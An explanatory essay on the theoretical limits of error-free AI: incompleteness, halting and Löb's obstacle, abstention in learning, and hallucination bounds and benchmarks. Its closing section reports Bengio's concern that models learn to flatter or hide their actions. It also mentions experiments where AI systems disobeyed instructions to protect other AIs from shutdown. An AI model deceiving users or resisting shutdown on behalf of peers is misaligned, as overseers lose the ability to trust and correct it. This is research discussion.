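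A proof oracle could keep all the readings and answer only if the proof works for each. The user then doesn't have to settle the ambiguity, but the oracle will abstain more often. Comparing translations also helps when they disagree, because a solver can look for a case where one is true and the other false. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) warns that two different translations can produce the same verdict. For example, "passengers get a refund if the flight is cancelled" and "passengers get a refund only if the flight is cancelled" are both true of a passenger who gets a refund for a cancelled flight. Only the first is true of a passenger who gets a refund for a long delay.

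Amazon's system shows users such a case whenever its translators disagree. This is probably the most practical remedy, because people who can't read logic can still say what should happen to a particular passenger. But sometimes they won't know. Ryanair's policy says that passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight leaves at least five hours late, but only the airline can decide whether this includes those who waited and took the flight, because the policy doesn't make that clear.

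## What a system that is never wrong must leave unanswered

A proof oracle will never give a wrong answer if the formal statement means exactly what the user meant, the checker has no bugs and every axiom is true. But it will sometimes have to abstain. A better prover or a faster computer would reduce the number of abstentions, but logicians proved in the 1930s that nothing could reduce it to zero.

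### Gödel's two theorems

Under Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any system of axioms and rules that meets three conditions has some statement that it can neither prove nor disprove. A program must be able to recognise the axioms and check the proofs. The system must be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. It must also be able to do some basic arithmetic with whole numbers, including addition and multiplication.

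The Zermelo-Fraenkel oracle's axioms meet these conditions if set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns against concluding that some truths are beyond all proof. Anyone can add an undecided statement as a new axiom and then prove it in one line. But if the enlarged system is still consistent, it meets the same conditions and so leaves some other statement undecided.

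Goodstein's theorem is a more natural example than Gödel's own undecided statements, which are enormous formulas of no other interest. It concerns sequences made by writing a number using powers of 2, replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1, then replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², it gives 3³ − 1 = 26, then 41, 60, 83, and the numbers keep growing for longer than any computer could follow. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. In 1982, Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is too weak to prove this. An oracle restricted to those axioms would have to abstain, but the Zermelo-Fraenkel oracle could prove the theorem.

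Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to systems with slightly more arithmetic than the first requires. No consistent system of that kind can prove its own consistency, though another system may be able to. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic using a principle that Peano arithmetic can't prove.

The second theorem also means that an oracle can never prove outright that a "don't know" is permanent. To do so, it would have to prove that its axioms can't prove some statement S. An inconsistent system proves everything, so this would also prove that the axioms are consistent, which the oracle can't do. It may be able to prove that *if* its axioms are consistent, they leave S undecided, as mathematicians have done for the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets.

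Gödel's theorems do not apply to some useful theories. Programs can prove or disprove every statement in the basic language of Euclidean geometry or of real-number arithmetic. The water tank's safety certificate consisted of simple inequalities between real numbers, so Gödel's theorems do not prevent a program from checking it.

### Programs that may never stop

Alan Turing proved a related limit a few years after Gödel. No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Running a program can confirm that it halts, but no amount of waiting can confirm that it never will. The theorem assumes unlimited memory. On a machine with fixed memory, a program that never halts must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so an observer could in principle detect the repetition. But the number of possible states doubles with every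 extra bit of memory, so the wait could be impractically long.

Turing's theorem also shows why a proof oracle must sometimes abstain. Suppose its axioms were true and settled every question of the form "does program P halt?" A program could then go through all possible proofs in order of length until it found a proof that P halts or a proof that it doesn't. This would determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

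Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No program can therefore determine correctly in every case whether another program will ever enter a harmful state. A computer can easily check whether a program contains a loop, because that is a property of the program's text. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs, such as the proofs Claude wrote for open-source libraries.

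### A program that an error-free system can't certify

Panigrahy and Sharan apply these ideas to AI. They call a system "human-level" if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too. Their main theorem is that an error-free, trusted system can't be human-level in this sense. The theorem applies to any program, whether it is a proof oracle or a neural network.

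Take an error-free system, A, that always replies and never acts at random. Somebody writes a program, G, that does the following:

1. Ask A whether G always halts.
2. If A answers "yes", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

G can ask about itself because a program can reconstruct its own source code. There are three possible replies:

| A's reply | What G does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | loops forever | A is wrong |
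| "no" | stops | A is wrong |
| "don't know" | stops | A has made no error |

If A is error-free, it must abstain. Anyone who assumes that A is error-free can therefore work out that G stops, although A can't give that answer.

This simple version fails if A sometimes runs forever, because G would then run forever too. Panigrahy and Sharan's full proof avoids this by having G check a record of A's work instead of running A. G takes as input a program P and a purported complete record of A examining P. If the record is genuine and ends with A certifying that P always halts, G runs P on that same input and returns "Not" followed by P's output. Otherwise, G returns 0.

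If A is error-free, G always halts, because it only runs programs that A has correctly certified. But an error-free A can never certify G. If it did, there would be a genuine record of it doing so, and G, given its own code and that record, would have to return "Not" followed by its own output. This is impossible, because no text is equal to itself with an extra word in front. The same holds if A acts at random, because any chance of it certifying G would make such a record possible.

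The same method works for other kinds of behaviour. If step 2 of the simple program makes G do something harmful, a system that checks for harm must abstain, and G is harmless only because the system abstains. This requires that A always finishes and does nothing harmful while it runs. A gatekeeper that blocked every uncertified program would block this one, with little loss.

### When the proof is short but the system needs years

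People usually want to know whether a program will do something before a deadline, and a computer can always settle that by running the program until then. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that an error-free system sometimes can't answer much faster than that.

Their program, H, queries A on whether H will halt within T steps. If A outputs "no", H halts at once. If A outputs anything else, H loops forever. H could therefore halt within T steps only if A's output were a wrong "no", so if A is error-free, H doesn't halt within T steps. This proof is the same length whether T is a thousand or a trillion.

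But A can't give that answer early. Suppose H takes 10 steps more than A. If A answers "no" after a million steps, H stops after 1,000,010, and if T is larger than that, A was wrong. A can safely answer "no" only after running for nearly T steps. If T is 10¹⁸ and the computer performs a billion steps a second, that takes about 32 years, even though a person who trusts A can prove the same answer in a few lines.

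Panigrahy and Sharan turn this into a route-finding problem. Each state of the computation becomes a point on a map, each step of the program becomes a one-way road, and the question is whether any route leads from the start to a halting state. For any size T, there is a map of that size on which an error-free, trusted system needs nearly T steps to report that there is no route, even though a short proof exists. Finite problems can therefore have the same kind of gap as the infinite problems Gödel and Turing studied.

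### The version for calibrated systems

One might try to avoid this problem by letting the system be uncertain. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that answers "halts" with some probability p, and call it calibrated if the program's real chance of halting is always within 0.25 of p. The same requirement applies to the answer "does not halt". The system is always allowed to abstain.

The program that defeats this system runs it many times on the question of whether the program itself halts, and estimates how often the system outputs "halts". If the estimate is more than half the time, the program loops forever, and if it is less than half, the program stops.

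| How often the system answers "halts" | Program's chance of halting | Chance that calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| more than half the time | at most 1% | more than 25% |
| exactly half the time | at most 10% | 25% to 75% |
| less than half the time, but sometimes | at least 99% | less than 75% |
| never | at least 99% | no requirement |

In the second row, the estimate usually never settles, so the program keeps querying. Only the last row is consistent with calibration. The program is therefore at least 99% likely to halt, but a calibrated system can never report that the program halts.

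Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system always abstains on this program, but their proof excludes only the answer "halts". With a tolerance of 0.25, the system could answer "does not halt" up to a quarter of the time and still meet the definition, though it would never give the right answer.

The theorem uses a definition much stricter than ordinary calibration, because it applies to every program separately. A weather forecaster can be badly wrong about one day and still be well calibrated over a year. The theorem therefore has little bearing on systems like Scientist AI, whose guarantee concerns the share of queries that get confidently wrong answers.

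### What the trusting human adds

Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and accept that an error-free system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The programs they use are designed only to defeat one particular system. Panigrahy and Sharan also speculate that programs may well consult an AI about themselves once AI systems have general-purpose abilities.

Engineers could build a new system, A′, that has all of A's abilities and also certifies G. But somebody could then write a version of G that uses A′ instead of A, and A′ could not certify that version. Similarly, by Gödel's theorem, adding axioms to a proof oracle can fill one gap but leaves another.

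The human's only advantage over A is the assumption that A is error-free. If A can reason about programs, it can prove "if A is error-free, then G halts" as easily as a person can. The person then assumes that A is error-free and concludes that G halts. If that assumption is wrong and a bug makes A certify G, then G loops forever and the person's conclusion is false.

Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of trust doesn't require the trust to be justified, so a system could stop being human-level without any change to its code, simply because people had started to trust it. The advantage isn't unique to humans, since a different AI that assumed A was error-free could certify G too. In practice, a second oracle could therefore certify what the first can't, at least until somebody wrote a program that consulted both.

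### Why this doesn't prove that minds are more than machines

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, used Gödel's work to argue that minds are essentially different from machines. His reasoning was that for every consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that the machine can't produce as true but that people can see is true. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989.

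The standard objection is that Gödel's formula is true only if the system is consistent. To see that the formula is true, people would have to see that the system is consistent, and it is very implausible that they could do this for every system. Even experts misjudge consistency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician Alonzo Church wrote to Gödel in 1932 suggesting that the theorem might not apply to Church's own system. Two other logicians later proved that Church's system was inconsistent.

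People have similar limits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* includes among the objections a sentence by the philosopher C. H. Whiteley, in essence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can consistently agree with it, but this doesn't show that Lucas is less intelligent than they are.

Panigrahy and Sharan avoid the standard objection by stating the missing premise, which is that people trust the system. They claim that people who trust an error-free system can solve some problem that it can't, not that people can outperform every possible AI.

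### Why a system can't vouch for its own proofs

A could certify G if it were allowed to assume, as its users do, that it is error-free. But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system can prove "if this system can prove S, then S is true" only if it can already prove S. A system therefore can't establish in general that its own proofs are correct.

Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second theorem. Call the system F.

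1. Suppose F proves "if F proves S, then S is true", but F doesn't prove S.
2. Add "S is false" to F as an axiom. The enlarged system is consistent, because a contradiction would amount to a proof of S in F.
3. In the enlarged system S is false, so it follows that F doesn't prove S.
4. But "F doesn't prove S" is equivalent to "the enlarged system is consistent". The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible.

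In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out what this would mean for an AI that acts only on proofs. Suppose the water tank's controller changes a setting only after proving that the change is safe. Engineers want to replace it with a faster controller that has the same axioms and follows the same rule. The old controller must first prove that the replacement would be safe, but it can't predict which settings the new one will choose. If it could, there would be less reason to replace it. It therefore needs the general principle that any setting the new controller proves safe is safe. Because both controllers use the same axioms, this is a claim about the old controller's own proofs, and by Löb's theorem it can prove the claim only for settings that it can already prove safe.

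*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that an AI can prove its successor's axioms consistent only if those axioms are weaker than its own. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. If engineers gave the first controller ten layers of extra axioms, each stating that the layer below is consistent, it could begin a chain of ten upgrades. Each new controller could prove less than the last, and the tenth couldn't approve an eleventh.

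Limiting the length of proofs doesn't avoid Löb's theorem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses a program called DupocBot, which cooperates with another program only if it finds a proof, no longer than some limit, that the other will cooperate. When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, it is easy to prove that if a short enough proof of cooperation exists, both copies will find it and cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that such a proof exists once the limit is large enough, so the two copies cooperate.

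### Ways around the obstacle

The obstacle is less serious for a proof oracle than for an AI that acts. If engineers want to replace the oracle's checker, the old one can accept a proof that the new one follows the same rules, because that is a claim about code. The old checker can't prove that the rules lead only to truths, but people already assumed this when they chose the axioms. A checker that receives a complete proof of S also doesn't need a general principle about proofs, because it can check that proof directly.

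*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions a similar remedy for AIs that act. The successor becomes an assistant that finds proofs and takes no actions, so the original AI must stay in place and check everything. Another option is to forbid a self-modifying AI from rewriting certain parts of its code, but if those parts included its logic, it could never improve that logic.

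The paper also describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that allow an endless chain of successors. Each AI can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. The paper's own proposal replaces "true" with a weaker notion, "assertible". A system can then affirm that everything it proves is assertible without running into Löb's theorem, but its designers have to accept that a successor's actions are "assertibly safe" instead of "safe".

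*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem in the standard logics that economists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model rational agents. These logics assume that an agent knows everything provable, knows whatever follows from its knowledge, and knows what it knows. They also assume that whatever the agent knows is true. Once the agent can consider sentences about its own knowledge, Löb's theorem applies and these assumptions become inconsistent. The paper proposes two alternative logics that avoid the inconsistency.

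Another approach is to give up proof. Stuart Armstrong observed that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, since an AI that is 99% confident in its successor hasn't proved anything about it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that he didn't show that such an agent would preserve its properties in its successors, and sketches results of that kind for agents that choose the action with the best expected outcome.

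### Betting on mathematics

An AI that takes this approach needs probabilities for mathematical statements as well as for facts about the world, and ordinary probability theory can't supply them. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then every true mathematical statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, implies it, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

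*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, based on a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. As trading continues, a slow process proves theorems one after another. The prices count as a "logical inductor" if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits.

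This one condition forces the prices to become sensible in many ways. Suppose the market charged 5 cents a share for statements like "this digit of π is a 7", for digits that nobody has calculated yet. A trader who bought every such share would collect $1 on about a tenth of them, for an average profit of 5 cents a share. After a million purchases the trader would be about $50,000 ahead. The condition rules out profits that keep growing like this, so the price has to approach 10 cents.

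The market's prices must also reflect connections between statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. If a program's output can't be both 0 and 1, but a share in each possibility costs 60 cents, a trader can sell one of each for $1.20. At most one will pay out $1, so the trader keeps at least 20 cents. When the axioms leave a statement undecided, neither its price nor its negation's settles at $0 or $1, but the two prices must approach a total of $1, because one share in each is together worth $1 whichever is true.

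Self-reference causes fewer problems for logical inductors than for Panigrahy and Sharan's programs. Consider the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". Traders would buy if the price were clearly below 50 cents, because the statement would be true, and sell if it were clearly above, because the statement would be false. The price therefore ends up extremely close to 50 cents. Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones, which is a probabilistic counterpart of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out.

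The main loss is that the system can now be wrong, since a statement priced at 99 cents may still be false. The guarantees also apply only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues have only weak bounds on how long that may be. A trader may make a limited profit without violating the condition, so the market's first million prices could all be absurd, and a user has no guarantee about today's answer. The algorithm also wastes computing power and has no way to direct more of it to the questions that deserve it. Garrabrant and colleagues call it theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

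### Would anyone ask these questions?

Most questions about machines don't come close to these limits, and an oracle will usually run out of time long before Gödel's theorems matter. If it can't determine whether one controller is safe, engineers can design a simpler one and ask about that instead. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that correctly decides whether any given program is safe, but a gatekeeper only has to approve enough safe programs to be useful.

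Mathematicians are more likely than other users to ask a proof oracle questions that its axioms can't settle. For example, nobody knows whether the usual axioms of set theory can settle Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is false, some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, and a computer could prove this by trying every pair of smaller primes. So if the axioms can't settle the conjecture, it must be true. But the oracle can't prove that its axioms leave the conjecture undecided, so its users might wait forever without being able to conclude that it is true.

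People will want to ask a powerful AI about itself and its successors, such as whether its axioms are consistent or whether everything a new version proves will be true. A proof oracle has to abstain on these questions. If it did prove that its own axioms were consistent, people should stop using it, because only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that. Confidence in the oracle has to come from somewhere else, such as a different system, long experience with the axioms, or people's own understanding of them.

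Self-reference can also arise when nobody has written a strange program. Suppose all the drivers in a city ask an error-free oracle whether a tunnel will be jammed at five o'clock. If it answers "yes", they stay away and the tunnel is clear. If it answers "no", they all use the tunnel and it jams. The oracle has to abstain, even if it can predict exactly how the drivers will respond to each answer. It could still tell one traffic engineer who kept the answer secret, or publish a probability. If a forecast of 30% keeps just enough drivers away that the tunnel jams on 30% of such days, the forecast is right. The more people and programs consult the same oracle before they act, the more often its answers will affect the events they predict.

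## How often a learned system that may abstain can answer

Most questions people ask an AI, such as whether a valve will hold or when somebody was born, have nothing to do with self-reference. Axioms don't settle them, so the system has to learn the answers from data. It can still try to avoid errors by abstaining whenever the data leave the answer uncertain. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how much such a system can answer.

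### Learning without mistakes

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, consider a learner that studies labelled examples and then produces a program that answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know" about new cases. They call the learner reliable if every "yes" and "no" is right, even when the set of examples is unlucky. A program that always answers "I don't know" would pass this test, so they also require the program to be useful, which means that with high probability it abstains on no more than a small share of cases. An unlucky set of examples can make it abstain more often.

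The core of their method is to keep every hypothesis that fits the data and answer only when all of them agree. Suppose all valves of a certain type fail at the same whole-number pressure, from 1 to 1,000 kilopascals, and hold at anything lower. This gives 1,000 hypotheses. If a valve holds at 500, the failure pressure must be higher, so 500 hypotheses drop out and the system can answer any question about pressures up to 500. It has to abstain if asked about 700, because the remaining hypotheses disagree. If a test then shows that a valve fails at 700, the system can also answer for pressures of 700 and above.

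If a system abstains whenever its remaining hypotheses disagree, and then learns the right answer, each abstention eliminates at least one false hypothesis. The true hypothesis always survives, so a system that starts with 1,000 hypotheses, one of them true, abstains at most 999 times and never errs. It may abstain all 999 times. Suppose the hypotheses are that a limit is 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000, and the true limit is 1,000. If people ask in order whether each number is within the limit, each abstention removes only one hypothesis. If the system could choose which numbers to test, it could halve the range each time and find the limit in about ten tests.

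*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives a framework that applies even when an adversary chooses the questions. The system learns the answer to a question only after it abstains. Whenever it does answer, it must be accurate, apart from a small permitted chance that the whole run fails. The total number of abstentions must have a limit that doesn't depend on how many questions arrive.

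All this assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. Suppose the valves also leak between 100 and 120 kilopascals because of a vibration that nobody thought of. After the test at 500, the system answers that a valve will hold at 110, since all its remaining hypotheses agree. It won't discover the mistake, because it didn't abstain. Li and colleagues require the limit on abstentions to hold even when none of the hypotheses is true, but they don't require accuracy in that case. The system therefore keeps answering, and it can detect the problem only if the evidence eliminates every hypothesis.

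Chance makes learning slower. If a valve fails at a given pressure only some of the time, one test rules nothing out. To learn a single probability to within ε, with at most a chance δ of failure, the method in *Knows What It Knows* abstains

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

times. For a margin of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, that is 738 abstentions. For a margin of 0.01, it is more than 18,000.

### When the system abstains too often to be useful

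Some simple rules require an enormous number of abstentions. Suppose an alarm has 20 switches and sounds only when every switch in a hidden group is on. The system sees a setting with ten switches on. It has to abstain, because the alarm will sound if the group is exactly those ten but not if it is all 20. The system then learns that the alarm stayed silent, but this rules out only groups contained in those ten switches. Every other set of ten is uncertain for the same reason, so the system could have to abstain on all 184,756 ways of choosing ten switches from 20.

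A system that may guess does far better by guessing "silent" whenever it is unsure. If the alarm then sounds, no switch that was off can belong to the group, so the system makes at most 20 mistakes. For the general version of this problem with n conditions, Li and colleagues compare n + 1 mistakes with a number of abstentions that grows at least as fast as 2ⁿᐟ², which is about 10¹⁵ for 100 conditions.

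Permitting even one mistake can greatly reduce the number of abstentions. In the valve example, it lowers the limit from 999 to 60, provided that somebody tells the system when it has made its mistake. The system abstains only when at least 33 hypotheses lie on each side of a question, and otherwise follows the majority. Each abstention removes at least 33 of the 1,000 hypotheses, so the system can abstain at most 29 times under this rule. If the majority is wrong, at most 32 hypotheses remain, and the system returns to the strict rule, under which it can abstain at most 31 more times.

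Abstention is most frequent where there is no pattern. Knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's, so an error-free system can only memorise the birthdays it has seen and abstain on the rest.

### Why language models make up facts

Language models often invent a date instead. Developers first train a model to imitate a huge body of text, which produces what they call a base model. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that some base models will generate falsehoods at a predictable rate even if all their training text is true. The argument runs roughly as follows:

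1. Suppose 20% of the facts in the training text appear exactly once. By a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the facts in further text of the same kind would be new.
2. A model that matches the statistics of the text must therefore devote about 20% of its output to facts it has never seen.
3. If nothing in the text separates true unseen statements from false ones, the model can't do so either. False ones are far more numerous, since each person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates.
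4. Nearly all of that 20% is therefore false.

Their simplest bound holds with 99% probability, on the assumption that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true:

rate of falsehoods ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n.

M is the share of training facts that appear once, F the number of true facts, H the number of possible falsehoods of the same kind, and n the number of training documents. The bound is 19.9% if M is 20%, n is 100 million, H is a million times F, and the miscalibration is zero.

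A model is "calibrated" here if it generates each kind of statement about as often as the training text contains it, which is not the word's ordinary meaning. The theory has no independent notion of truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" in this sense whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks.

The bound depends heavily on the type of fact. Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of all posts about somebody's lunch are the only record of that lunch. A calibrated model would then invent about half the lunches it describes. Titles of research papers usually appear in many places, and arithmetic follows rules, so Kalai and Vempala's argument gives no reason to expect errors about either.

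Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". They start from the idea that generating a true answer is at least as hard as recognising one:

error rate ≥ 2e − V/E − δ.

Here e is the error rate when the model's own probabilities are used to classify answers as valid or invalid, in a test where half the answers are valid and half are random errors. V is the largest number of valid answers for any question, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model and its training text give answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/E.

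A model that has no information about birthdays gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid and is wrong about the valid half. That makes e = 0.5 and δ = 0, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

For facts without a pattern, the 2025 paper derives a more specific bound:

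error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share whose question appears with an answer only once. For birthdays, with s = 20%, 100 million examples and δ = 0, this gives 18.0%. The paper also proves that some calibrated model would have an error rate of at most 20.1%, so the bound can't be much improved.

### Why errors are not inevitable

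OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Kalai and Vempala had given a similar caveat about their earlier bound. But people often read these theorems as proof that AI will always make things up, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* attributes that view to OpenAI, where several of the researchers work.

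The misreading leaves out δ. Suppose the training text always answers questions about birthdays, and a model always replies "I don't know". The model makes no errors, but its output is nothing like the training text, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero, where it rules nothing out. Kalai and colleagues mention a more useful example, a program that answers from a calculator and a table of known answers and abstains on everything else. The theorems do rule out a model that imitates its training text closely and also avoids errors about facts it can't know.

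After the imitation stage, developers could therefore train models to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess can never score less than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, counting only right answers ranks OpenAI's older model o4-mini above its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI reports that o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions and wrong on 75%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% and wrong on 26%, because it abstained on 52%.

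Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. For a confidence target t, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining earns 0. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 95% sure would expect 0.5 points, so it should answer.

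### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, gives a guarantee even if the model is bad and none of its hypotheses is true. The system returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Engineers take, for example, 999 questions that have known answers and weren't used to train the model. They score each right answer by the probability the model gave it, with lower probabilities getting higher scores. For a new question, the system returns every answer that scores no higher than the 900th lowest of these scores.

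If the new question comes from the same source as the other 999, its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The probability that it is among the lowest 900, and therefore in the set, is at least 90%. A worse model has to return larger sets to reach the same probability.

The 90% guarantee is an average over questions. If nine patients in ten have common illnesses and the set always includes their diagnosis, the guarantee holds even if the set never includes the right diagnosis for the one with a rare disease. Engineers can repeat the procedure for patients with rare diseases if they can identify the group and have enough known cases, but not for a single patient. The guarantee no longer holds if the questions change or an attacker chooses them.

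The 90% guarantee also does not apply to the answers given by a system that answers only when its set contains exactly one answer. Out of 1,000 questions, the system might produce sets of several answers for 800, all including the right one, and a single answer for each of the other 200 that is wrong half the time. The sets contain the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 questions, as guaranteed, but half of the answers that users receive are false.

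### How often frontier models are wrong

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures wrong answers and abstentions together. Models are given factual questions about fields such as law, health and software, without access to search. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining neither raises nor lowers it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported that only three models scored above zero, and the highest score was 4.8.

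Models improved quickly on those 6,000 questions. Artificial Analysis later recorded a net score of 20 for GPT-5.5, which answered 57% of the questions correctly. Subtracting the net score implies that it answered 37% incorrectly. On the same version of the benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a net score of 43 with 67% correct, which implies 24% incorrect.

In October 2026 the company removed the questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54. Its "hallucination rate" is 11%, which means that of the questions it didn't get right, it answered 11% wrongly and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest. If *a* is its percentage of right answers, then

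*a* − 0.11(100 − *a*) = 54,

so *a* is about 58.6. The same kind of calculation fills in the rest of this table:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6% | 4.6% | 36.8% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but it makes nearly five times as many errors as Carbon. Carbon is better if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. With Kalai and colleagues' penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, Carbon would average about 18 points per 100 questions and Fable 5.1 −130.

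Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the benchmark, 4%, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls its successor, Carbon, the model least likely to hallucinate. Argon's net score was outside the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. The article also takes Carbon's score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable, but that score reflects abstentions far more than errors.

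A model can get a low hallucination rate by abstaining. On the older version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Artificial Analysis therefore gives accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination rate in its main ranking, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Under that formula, Carbon would still lose points if it guessed whenever it now abstains, even if every guess were right. Kalai and colleagues asked for this kind of change to prominent rankings. But these figures come from a single benchmark of recall, and a model that can look things up may do much better.

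### How far abstention can reduce errors

Suppose a system's confidence is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, and it faces 1,000 questions:

| Confidence | Questions | Right if it answers | Wrong if it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 495 | 5 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 140 |

If the system answers all 1,000 questions, 20.5% of its answers are wrong. Abstaining on the 200 hardest reduces this to 8.1% and loses fewer than one right answer for every two errors avoided. Abstaining on the next 300 reduces it to 1% but loses four right answers for each error avoided. To go below 1%, the system would have to abstain on the last 500 as well, losing 99 right answers for each of the five remaining errors.

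A system that abstains at confidence *p* gives up *p*/(1 − *p*) right answers for each error it avoids, which is the same formula as the penalty for a wrong answer. The system is of little use when the permitted error rate is lower than its error rate on the questions it is surest about. Carbon abstained on roughly a third of the questions, and about one in 14 of its answers was still wrong. Amazon's logic checks had a similar error rate, with 5.6% of approved answers wrong, but lost many more correct answers, leaving 85% of them unapproved. These measurements give no reason to think a current model could answer many such questions from memory with only one error in a million. That would require a confidence of 99.9999%, which is realistic for a calculation or a checked proof but not for a half-remembered date.

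Even that reasoning holds only if the confidence is justified. The valve system's confidence that a valve would hold at 110 kilopascals was 100%, so no confidence threshold would have made it abstain.

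## Whether sound inference rules out deception

A proof oracle prevents a prover from getting a false statement accepted, whatever the prover's goals, as long as the trusted base is correct and the formal statement means what the user thinks it means. The prover can still mislead people by withholding proofs.

Probabilities have no such check. A single outcome can't show that a forecast was dishonest, and some questions never produce a record of outcomes to compare forecasts with. For example, nobody can observe another person's intentions or the harm that a rejected plan would have done.

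Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, nevertheless claims a similar one-sided guarantee for Scientist AI. The system may withhold what it knows, but people can trust it when it is highly confident. He covers uncertain events by restating them as claims about their probability. "The pipe will burst" is uncertain, but "the posterior probability of a burst is between 1% and 3%" is either true or false, because the prior and the data fix the posterior. The restated forecast is a mathematical statement, but nobody can check it because nobody can calculate the posterior. Bengio's guarantee depends entirely on what training produces, whereas it doesn't matter how developers trained a prover, because a proof checker tests every answer.

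### Where a motive to deceive might come from

In *Safety from Honesty*, Bengio and colleagues trace the danger to goals nobody chose. Language models first learn to imitate people, who want to survive and sometimes lie. Developers then reward the models for answers that please human graders. A model may therefore learn to flatter users, and a more capable one might learn to hide what it is doing.

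In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio put a lot of weight on the risk from AI imitating people. This surprised the host, Rob Wiblin, because companies work so hard to make their models pursue goals. Bengio replied that he worries about both, and mentioned experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. He finds this hard to explain as a way of earning reward, whereas protecting others like oneself is very human. He granted that nobody can be sure the companies' present methods will fail, but he doesn't think a 1% chance of disaster is acceptable.

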